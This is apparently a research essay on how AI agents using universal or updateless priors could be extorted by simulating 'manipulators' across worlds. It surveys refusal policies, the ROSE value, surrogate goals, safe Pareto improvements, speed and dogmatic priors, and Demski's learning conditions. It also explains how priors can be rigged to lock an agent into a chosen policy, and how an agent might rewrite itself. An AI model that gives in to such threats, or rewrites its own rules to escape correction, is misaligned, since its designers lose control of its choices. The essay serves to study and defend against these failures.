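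The participant who observed that malign hypotheses don't look malign from the inside also objects that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything, including whether to refuse. The agent can't dismiss its beliefs as malign, since that judgment would be another belief. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help if the agent sees a prediction of disaster but no threat.

The objection is strong against a design like Matolcsi's Oracle, whose users receive only a prediction. It is weaker against an agent that can list its hypotheses and work out why one of them predicts disaster. If the hypothesis contains someone who chose to cause the disaster because of the agent's policy, the agent has a reason to treat that disaster differently from an earthquake. The agent still needs reliable beliefs about that person's motives, and those beliefs come from the same prior.

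Two bargainers have a problem that a single agent doesn't, because a threat against one can benefit the other. In the earlier example, manipulators threatened to harm A if its talks with B failed, and the Nash solution then gave A 0.40 and B 0.60. B has no obvious reason to help A resist that threat. A could refuse alone by treating half as fair and applying Yudkowsky's rule to B. It would accept 0.40 with a probability just under 5/6, so B would expect no more than 0.50 and might as well ask for half. But B could reply that it is only applying the prior and the bargaining solution they agreed on, and that A is breaking the agreement. To avoid this dispute, they would have to agree on how to treat threats before choosing the prior and the bargaining solution.

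### Threateners who don't respond to refusal

Refusal deters a threatener only if the threatener responds to the target's policy. A committed threatener carries out its threat anyway, and a threatener may want to commit for that reason. In one forum exchange, a participant argued that the best reply to people who refuse predictable threats is to threaten them without first checking whether they'll pay. Ransomware criminals, for example, often can't check. A second participant replied that this works only if enough targets pay, and that an unconditional extortionist among firm refusers starts a war and loses it. The first answered that an unconditional refuser among unconditional extortionists is no better off.

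A simple invented model shows when threatening everyone pays. Suppose a threatener gains d from every target that gives in and spends k on punishing every target that refuses. If a fraction r of the targets refuse, its average gain is

(1 − r) × d − r × k,

which is positive when r is less than d/(d + k). For the blackmailer who asks for $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 herself, threatening everyone is profitable only if fewer than about one target in a thousand refuses. If punishing a refuser cost her only $10, it would be profitable even if 99% refused. Manipulators who only have to alter a simulation may be closer to the second case.

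In the comments on his post about commitment races, Kokotajlo discussed this problem with Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on bargaining between AI systems. Kokotajlo suggested an agent that maximises expected utility but has a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. It would test each situation it imagines for exploitation and avoid any action that clearly failed the test. Opponents might exploit the agent in ways the test misses, and a crude test might block good deals. Kokotajlo thought these problems might be manageable. An agent whose opponents are far more intelligent, or can simulate it in detail, is probably in trouble whatever rule it follows.

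DiGiovanni wasn't convinced such a rule could be made robust. It protects the agent from opponents who choose their best response to it, but opponents in a commitment race may not do that. They can reason that compromise would reduce their bargaining power, adopt their own rule against backing down, and avoid learning anything that might weaken that rule. He therefore thought Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races was inadequate.

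Kokotajlo replied that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited any more than a rock can, though others may still harm it. He granted that an agent that cares only about consequences will adopt the rule of never giving in only if it expects to meet few opponents of this kind, which nothing guarantees. DiGiovanni agreed, but stressed that a threatener who carries out a costly threat isn't necessarily stupid, since it may be following a commitment that looked profitable when made. He expected such commitments to be rare because they seem to require extreme values and little to lose.

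They came to agree on most of the substance. Refusal prevents a threatener from profiting from the refuser, but the threatener may still harm the refuser. For an updateless agent, the earlier condition for giving in therefore still applies, except that f now covers only threateners who would punish a known refuser. In the example with B, if the manipulators are committed, A's mixed response to a demand for 0.60 is worth about 0.29 to A under the shared prior, while accepting 0.40 is worth about 0.39.

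Even among threateners who claim to be committed, f may be small. In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that an extortionist does best by making the target believe in a punishment and then saving the resources it would take to carry it out. A target with only a rough idea of the extortionist can't tell real commitment from a bluff, so real commitment gives the extortionist no advantage. But the better an agent understands the manipulators, the less this protects it. A bargainer who could work out exactly what their program does would know which of them follow through, so they would have a reason to follow through.

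Dai was more pessimistic than Kokotajlo because people often give in to threats, including threats of hell that he regards as bluffs, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be equally bad at refusing. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. That is a fair point about societies, but no government exists to suppress extortion between worlds in a prior, and the members of any substitute would have to coordinate without meeting.

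### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that refuses threats still wants to accept good offers, so it has to tell the two apart. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an artificial agent that publicly changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it. Blackmailers who believe this would probably leave it alone. But blackmail is difficult to define, and a badly written rule could also forbid the agent from bribing some of its enemies to become allies, which it might still want to do.

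A shopkeeper threatened by an extortionist can work out his baseline, the outcome if they had no dealings, because he knows what would happen to his window if the extortionist never came in. This baseline is much harder to define for agents in worlds that never interact.

Suppose manipulators run copies of an agent and give them good lives, worth 5 to the agent, if its policy is to comply. If its policy is to refuse, they run no copies, which is worth 0. The agent faces these same two outcomes whether the proposal is an offer or a threat, which depends on what the manipulators would have done without the scheme. If they would have run no copies, it is an offer. If they would have given the copies good lives anyway, perhaps for research, it is a threat to withhold those lives. If they would have run a few copies, worth 2, complying leaves the agent 3 better off than it would have been and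 refusing leaves it 2 worse off, so the proposal is partly an offer and partly a threat.

To find the baseline, the agent has to imagine the manipulators with no interest in influencing other worlds. That could mean the same civilisation without this one project, or one with a different history that never developed such interests. The two might treat the copies quite differently, and the prior doesn't determine which is the right comparison. Manipulators who know that the agent accepts offers also have a reason to disguise their threats as offers.

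The problem comes up even when the parties meet. In Chicken, two drivers who have both decided to go straight can each call the other's refusal to swerve a threat to crash. Armstrong's critic thought that Yudkowsky's penalties for unfairness were "pure blackmail", though he approved of them in this case. Whether the critic is right depends on whether the baseline is a breakdown or the deal that Yudkowsky considers fair. Two agents that each choose the baseline by their own idea of fairness may end up in conflict.

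### The ROSE value

Bargaining theorists can avoid classifying each demand by choosing a solution that threats don't affect. Diffractor, a pseudonymous forum writer, looked for one because several standard solutions reward players for finding ways to hurt each other. One of these is the CoCo value, which applies when players can pay each other money. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that this value depends on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. With two players, the result of that contest is the disagreement point, and the players divide the remaining gains equally.

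Diffractor starts with a case where Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. In this invented example, Bob runs a workshop next to Alice's guesthouse, and the figures are in dollars.

| What Bob does | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | 20 | 40 |
| Works quietly | 70 | 30 |
| Sounds a siren all night | −100 | 38 |

Alice and Bob earn the most in total, $100, when both work quietly. In the CoCo contest, Bob would choose the siren because it leaves him $138 ahead of Alice. Working quietly produces $162 more in total than the siren. This gain is split equally, so each gets $81 more than with the siren, which leaves Alice with −$19 and Bob with $119. If Bob buys a siren that costs Alice $200, his share rises to $169.

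Diffractor's solution, the ROSE value, gives Bob $40, the most he could get by doing what is best for himself. Alice gets the rest of the largest total, $60. Bob works quietly and Alice pays him $10, plus perhaps a cent so that he prefers the deal. A louder siren changes nothing, since Bob wouldn't choose to use it for its own sake.

A simpler rule would treat working as usual as the disagreement point and divide the $40 of extra value equally, so that Alice got $40 and Bob $60. Diffractor rejects this because a tiny change in Bob's tastes could change the result greatly. If Bob enjoyed the siren slightly more, valuing a night of it at $40.01, the siren would become the disagreement point and his share would jump to about $120. Under the ROSE value, he would get $40.01. A player who slightly enjoys hurting the other can therefore ask for slightly more, but not for an amount proportional to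 the harm.

Diffractor shows that in this one-sided case, no other solution meets all five of these conditions: each player gets at least what it can guarantee on its own, no available gains are wasted, adding duplicate options doesn't change the outcome, adding free buttons that destroy utility doesn't change it either, and Bob never does worse by having more options.

The proof starts from a different game, in which Bob can either press a button that produces the ROSE payoffs or take any of his original actions that leave Alice at least as well off as the button does. No option is better for Bob than the button, so the solution must be the ROSE payoffs. The next step adds buttons that let Bob destroy any amount of his own or Alice's utility and have no other effect. By assumption, these don't affect the solution. Adding his remaining original actions doesn't affect it either, because he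 could already get the same results by pressing the ROSE button and destroying some utility. The last step removes the ROSE button and the destructive buttons, which leaves the original game. Bob can't do better with fewer options, but he can still guarantee himself the same amount by choosing his favourite action, so he gets that amount and Alice gets the rest.

One reader objected that a baker who has already baked a loaf would get a cent for it, because he has no better use for the bread. The reader then imagined the baker calling Alice before he starts baking. If she knew she would want the bread, she would commit to paying slightly more than his costs. The terms can therefore depend on when the players apply the solution, and updateless bargainers would presumably apply it before the baking.

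Diffractor extends the value to games where both players can act, and then to larger groups, but is less certain that these versions are the right ones. These versions resist free buttons that destroy utility, but not every kind of conditional threat. After an earlier attempt had failed, Diffractor later thought of a solution that provably avoided the known problem, but it still needed a lot of work. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players would have to bargain over which to use.

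The ROSE value is attractive for dealing with a party known only through a prior because it depends on what that party would do for its own sake, rather than on the vague question of what would have happened without any dealings. If the manipulators get nothing from harming A, their threat shouldn't affect A's share, and A and B would return to 0.50 each. But A and B have to know the manipulators' options and values to work this out, and programs with similar weights may contain manipulators who want very different things. The manipulators also can't receive money from another world, so the two sides would need some other way to compensate each other. Even if they found one, a committed threatener could still refuse the ROSE value.

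### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties who can't agree on who should concede may still be able to make conflict less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a formal way to do this in 2022. In their model, people have representatives play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play. The people may be able to give the representatives a different game that, under certain assumptions about how they play, is guaranteed to leave everyone at least as well off as the original game would. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement.

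The Center on Long-Term Risk, which describes work on such changes in its April 2026 agenda, uses a more general definition. Let p be the list of programs that the agents would otherwise use to bargain, and let f(p) be the changed programs (this f is unrelated to the probability of punishment). The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some specified set, f(p) gives every agent at least as much as p does. Nobody has to agree on what a fair deal is or know which p the agents would otherwise use.

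One such change is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose the man who demands $50 from the shopkeeper will break a $500 window if he is refused, and the shopkeeper pays four times out of five. The shopkeeper loses 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $500 = $140 on average. He now puts a worthless vase on the counter and hires a manager who minds losing the vase slightly more than losing the window, and who gives in to either threat four times out of five. The man threatens the vase instead, provided that smashing it is no more trouble than breaking the window. He still collects $40 on average, but the shopkeeper's average loss falls from $140 to $40.

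Another method is renegotiation. In the Center's example, two agents bargain over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both propose a fight without the device. Because their proposals match, they fight without it, and both expect to do better than if it were used.

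An agent may still worry that its willingness to limit the damage will encourage the other side to demand more. One safeguard is to require each agent to make the same demands it would make if the other had not joined the scheme. A stricter one requires each agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't join. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not its opponent joins, but would have asked for 50% if it had known that the opponent would stay out, meets only the first requirement. Agents might also insist on different improvements and fail to agree on one. The Center's earlier post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* discusses a class of renegotiation programs that could partly solve this.

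Agents in different worlds would find it hard to meet the conditions under which each is known to want such a scheme. In the 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the agents can verify exactly how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments. A manipulator that can simulate A might do this, but A can only infer the manipulator's program from its own prior, and renegotiation requires both sides to check each other. A surrogate goal seems more promising because the threatener mainly has to verify what the target now cares about. The Center is investigating whether this could replace the stricter verification.

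Even a surrogate goal that works perfectly wouldn't restore A's half of the unit. A and B reach an agreement in that example, so nobody carries out the threat, and A's whole loss comes from its weaker bargaining position, which a surrogate goal doesn't change. A surrogate goal would help more if the agent had decided to refuse. With a weight of 0.02, certain punishment and a harm of 10, the agent's expected loss from refusing is 0.2. If the manipulators directed the same threat at something of no real value, that expected loss would be almost zero.

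The manipulators would have to be willing to threaten the surrogate instead, though. Those who want concessions might switch if the new threat worked equally well and was slightly easier to carry out, but those who want the harm for its own sake would not. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An updateless agent could include one in its policy from the start, but a committed threatener may have fixed the harm it will inflict without considering that its target might adopt a surrogate goal.

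## Choosing a prior that leaves manipulators out

An agent in the earlier model gives in when q × f × L > (1 − q) × c. A policy of refusal lowers f, the probability of punishment, except against committed threateners. A different prior could lower q, the weight of the manipulators' world, which would help against committed threateners too.

### Starting from present beliefs

Wyeth advises anyone who wants to become updateless to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. The agent takes its current probabilities as its prior and keeps to the policy that is best under that prior.

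In Wyeth's example, Omega offers $10 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to someone who would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, a policy of refusing the $10 is worth $500 on average and a policy of accepting it is worth $5, so an agent that is already updateless refuses. Someone who hears about the deal only after learning that the coin landed tails seems to do best by taking the $10. Wyeth admits that his intuition about such cases varies with the circumstances.

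A prior of this kind excludes every world that the agent's evidence had ruled out by the starting date. An agent that already knows it is on Earth gives Lizard World no weight and can ignore the lizards.

Wyeth's main reason is that updateless agents sacrifice value for the sake of worlds their designers know aren't theirs. He also points out that a new agent that can rewrite its own code will usually damage itself if it doesn't yet know which parts to leave alone. His earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, adds that some versions of updateless choice don't update on mathematics either. One mathematical mistake could leave such an agent following a bad strategy forever.

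The advice is harder to apply to an agent that can modify itself, because it may want to stop updating as early as its first day. Wyeth suggests withholding the ability to self-modify until the agent is about as intelligent as people are, or letting only its designers change its code. He would also love to see a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but he doesn't know how to build one.

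In a commitment race, an agent that waits to learn more before committing may find that its opponent has already committed. Wyeth thinks people have lost almost nothing by not being updateless, because hardly anyone in real life faces a predictor like Omega. That reason is weaker for agents that can predict each other well, which are the ones at risk of acausal extortion.

Starting from present beliefs also does nothing about manipulators who simulate the agent and copy its observations exactly, since no evidence counts against them.

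Present beliefs may also include many other worlds. In a discussion with Wyeth, a critic suggested that our universe might be a program that runs every other program, a few steps at a time, or might belong to an infinite collection of mathematical worlds. A program that runs everything can be shorter than a program for one particular world, and the critic saw no way for observation to rule it out. Wyeth replied that such a program counts as simple only if one already measures simplicity by program length. Specifying our place in the collection would also take roughly as many bits as the shorter program saves.

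Even so, Wyeth gave hypotheses of this kind a probability of about 33%. He expected that a superintelligence could dismiss them, mostly by armchair reasoning, but he had no argument that persuaded the critic. An agent that took his beliefs as its permanent prior would therefore give about a third of its weight to hypotheses that may contain every computable manipulator. The share any one group of manipulators gets would depend on the same uncertain bit counts as before.

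### Changing the reference machine

Bargainers who want to keep a universal prior could look for a reference machine on which manipulators' worlds have long descriptions. Leike and Hutter show how much can depend on the choice of machine in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts from a universal prior over all computable environments, updates on what it observes, and maximises its expected future reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

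Changing the machine shifts the limit on wrong predictions by at most a constant on any computable sequence. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI's decisions.

The proof uses a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The construction starts with an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior in the proportion 1 to ε. The mixture is still a universal prior because it gives some weight to every computable environment.

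If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects doing so to be worth more than 0.01. AIXI updates on everything it sees, but as long as it obeys, it sees just what the ordinary prior predicts, so it never gets evidence that the punishment is imaginary.

An agent with such a prior can perform very badly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy under which it predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing. If AIXI cared only about the next reward, no threat of later punishment would affect it, and it would learn to predict well.

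Nobody in the punishing environment decides whether to punish, so refusing can't deter anything. The environment works like a committed threatener with a very large weight. A machine that produces this prior need not penalize ordinary hypotheses heavily. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the bad one when ε is 0.01. Running the bad machine's programs on the ordinary one requires a longer translator, because the translator must include the policy.

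Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, so the results don't show that a typical machine is this bad. But they also report that the search for a natural machine has failed. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability based on how easily the others simulate it, and found that no stable set of probabilities exists. One could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but that requires choosing the standard machine.

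The same mixing trick can protect an agent. Suppose the agent gives 99.9% of its prior to its best current description of the world and 0.1% to the original universal prior. If the description contains no manipulators, the weight of a manipulators' world falls from 0.02 to 0.00002. In the earlier example, where the agent lost 0.1 by complying and punishment was certain, the smallest harm that would make it give in rises from 4.9 to about 5,000.

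This is a softer version of Wyeth's advice, since the agent still gives every computable world some weight and can learn that its favoured description is wrong. Learning this would take about 10 more bits of evidence. The protection fails if the threatened harm can be large enough, or if the manipulators live in a world that the favoured description allows.

### Penalising long computations

Programs that contain manipulators may be short, but they have to run for a very long time before the manipulators evolve. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises long running times. Doubling a program's running time roughly halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does, so a program of length n that runs for t steps has a weight of about 2^(−n)/t.

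A program that takes 2^300 steps gets a penalty of 300 bits. But the true description of our world probably gets a similar penalty, because computing our universe also takes a very large number of steps.

Manipulators may even gain from the change. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the true description of an agent's observations has 450 bits and takes 2^400 steps. A group of manipulators lives in a smaller world and simulates only what the agent looks at, so their description has 500 bits but takes 2^300 steps.

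| | Real world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of program in bits | 450 | 500 |
| Penalty for running time in bits | 400 | 300 |
| Total under the universal prior | 450 | 500 |
| Total under the speed prior | 850 | 800 |

The universal prior gives the real world 2^50 times the weight of the simulation, and the speed prior favours the simulation by the same factor. The speed prior therefore protects the agent only from manipulators whose worlds take at least about as much computation to run as ours.

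Wyeth's critic remarked that the observable universe looks wasteful, unlike a draw from a distribution that penalises size. An agent with a speed prior would tend to doubt that anything computes the insides of distant stars. It would also bet against large quantum computers working, because ordinary computers seem unable to simulate them efficiently. An updateful agent could correct some of this with evidence, but an updateless agent would keep using the original weights to make trade-offs between worlds.

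A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether updateless agents would want to exclude some hypotheses that need a lot of computation, such as universes whose inhabitants search for users of the Solomonoff prior in order to simulate them. The reader guessed that it depends and that one could argue either way.

### Filtering out simulations

A more direct approach is to remove the hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the agent. In the discussion of Christiano's original argument, a commenter suggested that this should be easy, because simulators can tamper only with what a simulated agent sees. If an agent always acts as if it were outside any simulation, the real agent will learn from untampered evidence, and what happens to its simulated copies doesn't matter. On this view, simulators can influence an agent only if it deliberately allows them to.

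Another participant replied that it is unclear how to specify which hypotheses to remove. The commenter agreed and said they had overlooked that the filter has to be formally defined.

Manipulators' programs are hard to filter out because no line in them marks the result as a simulation. To find the simulators, a filter would have to work out what happens in the world each program describes. Even in the Game of Life, no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether a given structure will ever appear, because the Game of Life can carry out any computation.

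Someone would also have to decide what counts as a simulation. A filter that removed every world in which anyone models anyone else would probably remove the real world, since people predict each other all the time and bargaining between updateless agents depends on such predictions. A narrower filter might remove only worlds whose inhabitants run a detailed copy of the agent and feed it false observations. But this filter would not remove Lizard World, because the lizards can influence the agent without doing this.

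Kosoy thought the problem went beyond designs that use the universal prior explicitly. Any realistic agent has to reason abstractly about a world too complex for it to emulate. If the agent finds good reason to believe that an alien superintelligence wants to simulate it, it seems rational for the agent to conclude that it is probably in such a simulation. A filter would have to block that conclusion however the agent reached it, ideally without blocking the similar reasoning that the agent needs to predict ordinary opponents.

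### Treating the agent as part of the world

Wyeth traced the manipulators' advantage to the bits that the true description uses to pick out a thinking being. The true description might not need those bits under a prior that already accounted for its user being part of the world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own policy as outside the world. In the new theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else and updates on both.

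Agents that predict each other face a regress, because each has to predict what the other predicts about it. Meulemans and colleagues handle this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The agents can then consider a class of hypotheses that includes all computable universes as well as the one they are in, so their predictions of each other are consistent.

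The theory keeps a Solomonoff prior over these universes, so it doesn't exclude manipulators, whose worlds are also computable. It requires their programs to reproduce the agent's actions as well as its observations, but a detailed simulation of the agent would do that anyway. Each hypothesis must also still pick out one agent's stream of actions and observations from everything else in its universe. Simulators who copy only important decision-makers might make that easier, as they do under the ordinary universal prior.

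These agents also reason much as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior makes an agent's policy informative about its surroundings, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents. An agent can then treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will cooperate, which is useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. But evidential decision theory also recommends paying both the blackmailer and the predictor who writes about termites, so these agents could be easier to extort than updateless agents.

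In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the world from outside, including which computations are running in it, rather than what one observer sees. The agent looks for its own program among those computations instead of starting from a pointer to its sensors. Like other infra-Bayesian agents, it works with sets of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst result within a set, so it can use hypotheses that leave some things unspecified.

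If the pointers dropped out entirely, then using the invented figures from the comparison of Dai's two descriptions, the real world would need 300 bits for its laws and starting conditions, and the manipulators' world would need 310 if its starting conditions were simple. The number of simulations would no longer affect the weight. The real world would be about a thousand times as probable as the manipulators' world, whereas with the pointers included, the simulations together had a thousand times the weight of the real world.

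This calculation is a best case, and it isn't Kosoy's result. The manipulators' world would keep about a thousandth of the weight, so a threat could still work if the harm were large enough. Whether simulators have any influence may also depend on which type of agent one builds, given Kosoy's suspicion about one type in her wider theory.

A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a closely related theory, formal computational realism, in which agents learn about logic but always judge questions of physics by their prior. Such an agent would keep giving weight to Lizard World even after finding itself on Earth. Removing the pointers would reduce the problem of simulations for this agent, but not the problem of threats from worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

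### Whether exclusion is self-deception

If other worlds can affect what an agent cares about, an agent that ignores them seems to be fooling itself. The imaginary opponent in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises this objection, arguing that anyone who limits the links between worlds in a prior has to explain why reality limits them too, or else is "simply advising people to be delusional".

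The objection is weaker against Wyeth's proposal, which mostly excludes worlds that the agent has evidence against. It is stronger against the speed prior and the filter, which lower a world's weight because the world takes a lot of computation or is inconvenient. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.02 and certain punishment, an agent that sets the weight to zero will refuse. Judged by the beliefs it held before that change, refusing leaves it 0.102 worse off than complying.

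One answer is that those earlier beliefs were wrong. A reader of Demski's post suggested that a good prior would give strange gods a low probability from the start, and that working out what a prior should contain is part of philosophy. An agent that lowered a probability on such philosophical grounds would be correcting a mistake. This reply is fair in principle, but a world isn't improbable just because it contains manipulators, and nobody has yet produced a philosophical argument for giving those worlds in particular a low probability.

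An agent could also act *as if* a manipulator's world had no weight without believing it. This avoids self-deception, but it amounts to a policy of refusing, with the usual risk from committed threateners. It is also cruder than refusing only threats, because the agent will turn down good offers from the excluded worlds too.

Two bargainers have a better defence, because they could agree to leave manipulators out of their calculations. They use a shared prior to judge their agreement, and neither has to believe it. The farmers who went back to even odds after studying the clouds weren't deceiving themselves about the weather. In the same way, A and B could each keep their own opinion about whether the manipulators exist.

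### How accurate the prior has to be

Each of these priors could give too much weight to some other kind of world. The speed prior favours inhabitants of worlds that take little computation to run, and an agent that fixes its present beliefs as a prior favours whoever would be powerful if one of its mistaken beliefs were true. If a prior gives a class of worlds too much weight by a few orders of magnitude, anyone in those worlds who realises this has the same opportunity that the universal prior may give to inhabitants of simple worlds.

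The error an agent can tolerate in its prior depends on how much harm anyone can threaten. Suppose the manipulators' world should have a weight of one in a million, the agent loses c = 0.1 by complying, punishment is certain, and complying attracts no further demands. The agent gives in if its prior gives that world a weight above c/(c + L), where L is the threatened harm.

| Largest possible harm (L) | Weight at which the agent gives in | Error it can tolerate |
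|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 91,000 times |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 9,900 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | almost none |

If no harm can exceed 1, the agent is safe even if the prior overstates the weight by more than four orders of magnitude. If a harm of 1,000 is possible, overstating the weight by a factor of 100, or less than 7 bits, is enough to make the agent give in. Ordinary programs need about that many extra bits on Leike and Hutter's bad machine when ε is 0.01. Bit counts for manipulators' worlds are uncertain by hundreds or thousands of bits, so no one can currently promise accuracy to within 7 bits for any prior that includes such worlds.

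The objection is therefore serious for agents whose utilities allow enormous losses, but fairly mild for other agents. It also applies only to worlds whose inhabitants can exploit the error. If a prior gives far too much weight to a universe of cold gas, for example, nobody there can take advantage of it.

### Agreeing on what to exclude

A single agent can choose its own prior, but a bargainer needs the other party to accept the same exclusions, and their interests may differ. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit. If they fail to agree, one group of manipulators, with a weight of 0.02, will harm A by 10, and another group, with a weight of 0.005, will harm B by 10. The Nash solution gives the following shares, depending on which worlds A and B leave out.

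| Worlds they exclude | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Those that threaten A | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Those that threaten B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Excluding both groups looks fair, but B would lose 0.08 compared with excluding neither. B can say that it prefers the original prior because it doesn't believe in deceiving itself, and A may have no way to tell whether B is sincere. If B wants compensation, the two have to bargain first over which prior to use. They also need some way to value that first bargain, but their own beliefs clash, which is why they wanted a shared prior. Each might then commit to a set of exclusions that favours it before hearing from the other, which would put them back in a commitment race.

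Wyeth's advice is especially hard for bargainers to apply because it doesn't settle whose present beliefs they should use. A workable compromise might be to start from a broad prior and update it only on evidence that both parties have. Both farmers know they live on Earth, so they can exclude Lizard World while still ignoring what each concluded from the clouds. This would preserve the even odds that made their promise worthwhile and remove one source of extortion.

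This would work best for parties who have met and can check what each other knows. Strangers in different worlds may share little evidence beyond mathematics and the fact that each of them exists, and that evidence would exclude few manipulators. They also can't fall back on an obviously correct prior, and Wyeth doubts that one exists.

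## Keeping a broad prior but limiting or revising its hold

Bargainers who can't find a prior without manipulators could keep a broad one and limit its effect on their actions. Demski has suggested that an agent should eventually take account of each fact it learns and, more recently, that the hypotheses in its prior should bargain with each other. Other researchers suggest that the agent revise its prior whenever it thinks of a possibility it had missed. These proposals address general problems with updateless choice, and neither Demski nor the other researchers test them against extortion by manipulators. The tests below are therefore new, and they reuse the invented figures from the earlier examples.

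### Letting the evidence catch up

Demski's main example is the endless mugging, in which Omega returns every week with the same coin toss and an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much to benefit a world that never existed. For those who would still pay happily, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, so that the agent pays for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

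Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent would stop. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything it had seen. At time t, the agent makes an updateless decision with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. This prior may leave out much of the agent's recent evidence, but every fact the agent sees eventually becomes part of it.

Suppose f(t) is half of t, so the agent always uses the beliefs it had at half its present age. Omega first calls in week 100 and reveals that the coin landed tails. The agent pays through week 199, for a total of $10,000, because the beliefs it is using still give heads a probability of one half. In week 200 it starts using its beliefs from week 100, which include the result, so it refuses. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would never stop paying, because its prior would never include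 the latest toss. Demski wants this combination, in which an agent learns what kind of problem it faces and still pays in an ordinary mugging.

The condition doesn't say how long the lag should be, so an agent that updates on everything immediately satisfies it, and so does one that takes a million years to notice that it lives on Earth. Demski uses the condition to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn, although people who apply updateless choice to a problem usually assume that the agent has learned what the problem is. He doesn't necessarily endorse the condition as a rule of rationality.

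Under this condition, a manipulator in a world that the evidence has ruled out loses its hold. If the evidence arrives in week 10, the agent with the half-age rule stops complying in week 20, however large the threat. But manipulators who know the rule will make their demands early and ask for something permanent. A and B, the two agents dividing one unit, have this problem because they sign only one deal. If they sign in week 15, the manipulators' world still has its weight of 0.02 and A gets 0.40. If they wait until week 20, each gets 0.50. A therefore wants to wait, while B wants to sign at once.

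The condition does nothing about manipulators whose simulations match the evidence.

### Limiting how much one world can depend on another

Demski's other approach keeps ordinary updateless choice and changes the prior. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are also best according to P_n. The acts that are best under the original prior must therefore eventually match those that are best under the agent's later beliefs. This can happen if the prior limits how much payoffs in one world depend on what the agent does in another. The endless mugging has no such limit, since another $10,000 is at stake in the heads world every week.

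Using the earlier figures, suppose manipulators with a weight of 0.02 make a new demand every week, and the agent loses 0.1 in the real world each time it gives in. If the prior allows at most 10 units of harm in the manipulators' world to depend on the agent's acts in the real one, avoiding all of that harm is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Each concession has an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so the agent makes at most two. Without the limit, it might keep giving in forever. But if the two worlds have equal weight, the agent could make up to 100 concessions under the same limit, so it still needs a prior that doesn't greatly overstate the manipulators' weight. The limit also doesn't help A and B, because the threat against A is a single harm of 10, which the limit allows.

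Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out endless muggings or Lizard World, so a prior with such a limit may be wrong. He compares the limit to the assumption that the world contains no deadly traps. People who study learning often need that assumption, because exploring isn't rational if one wrong step might be fatal, but they don't believe it is strictly true. He also suspects that agents with limited computing power might have the limit automatically, since they can only believe in finitely many specific links between worlds at a time. That would bound the number of links, but a single link can carry a very large threat.

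It is an open problem whether any prior can be broad enough to learn from and still meet the condition. A comment on the post argues that no agent can both follow its prior perfectly and learn, because learning eventually means dropping the links with worlds that didn't happen.

### Whether a learning agent would rewrite itself

An agent that updates late may not want to stay that way. Demski's imaginary opponent argues that any departure from updateless choice gives an agent a reason to modify itself. For example, in week 100 the agent with the half-age rule judges by its beliefs from week 50. By those beliefs, each payment it will fail to make after week 199 costs it $4,950 on average. So if it can bind itself to keep paying, it will do so at once, and the learning rule will never take effect.

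Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents don't modify themselves, so this supposed advantage was only a conjecture. He also expected an agent with a broad prior to modify itself out of ignorance, because many of the possibilities it took seriously would be nonsense.

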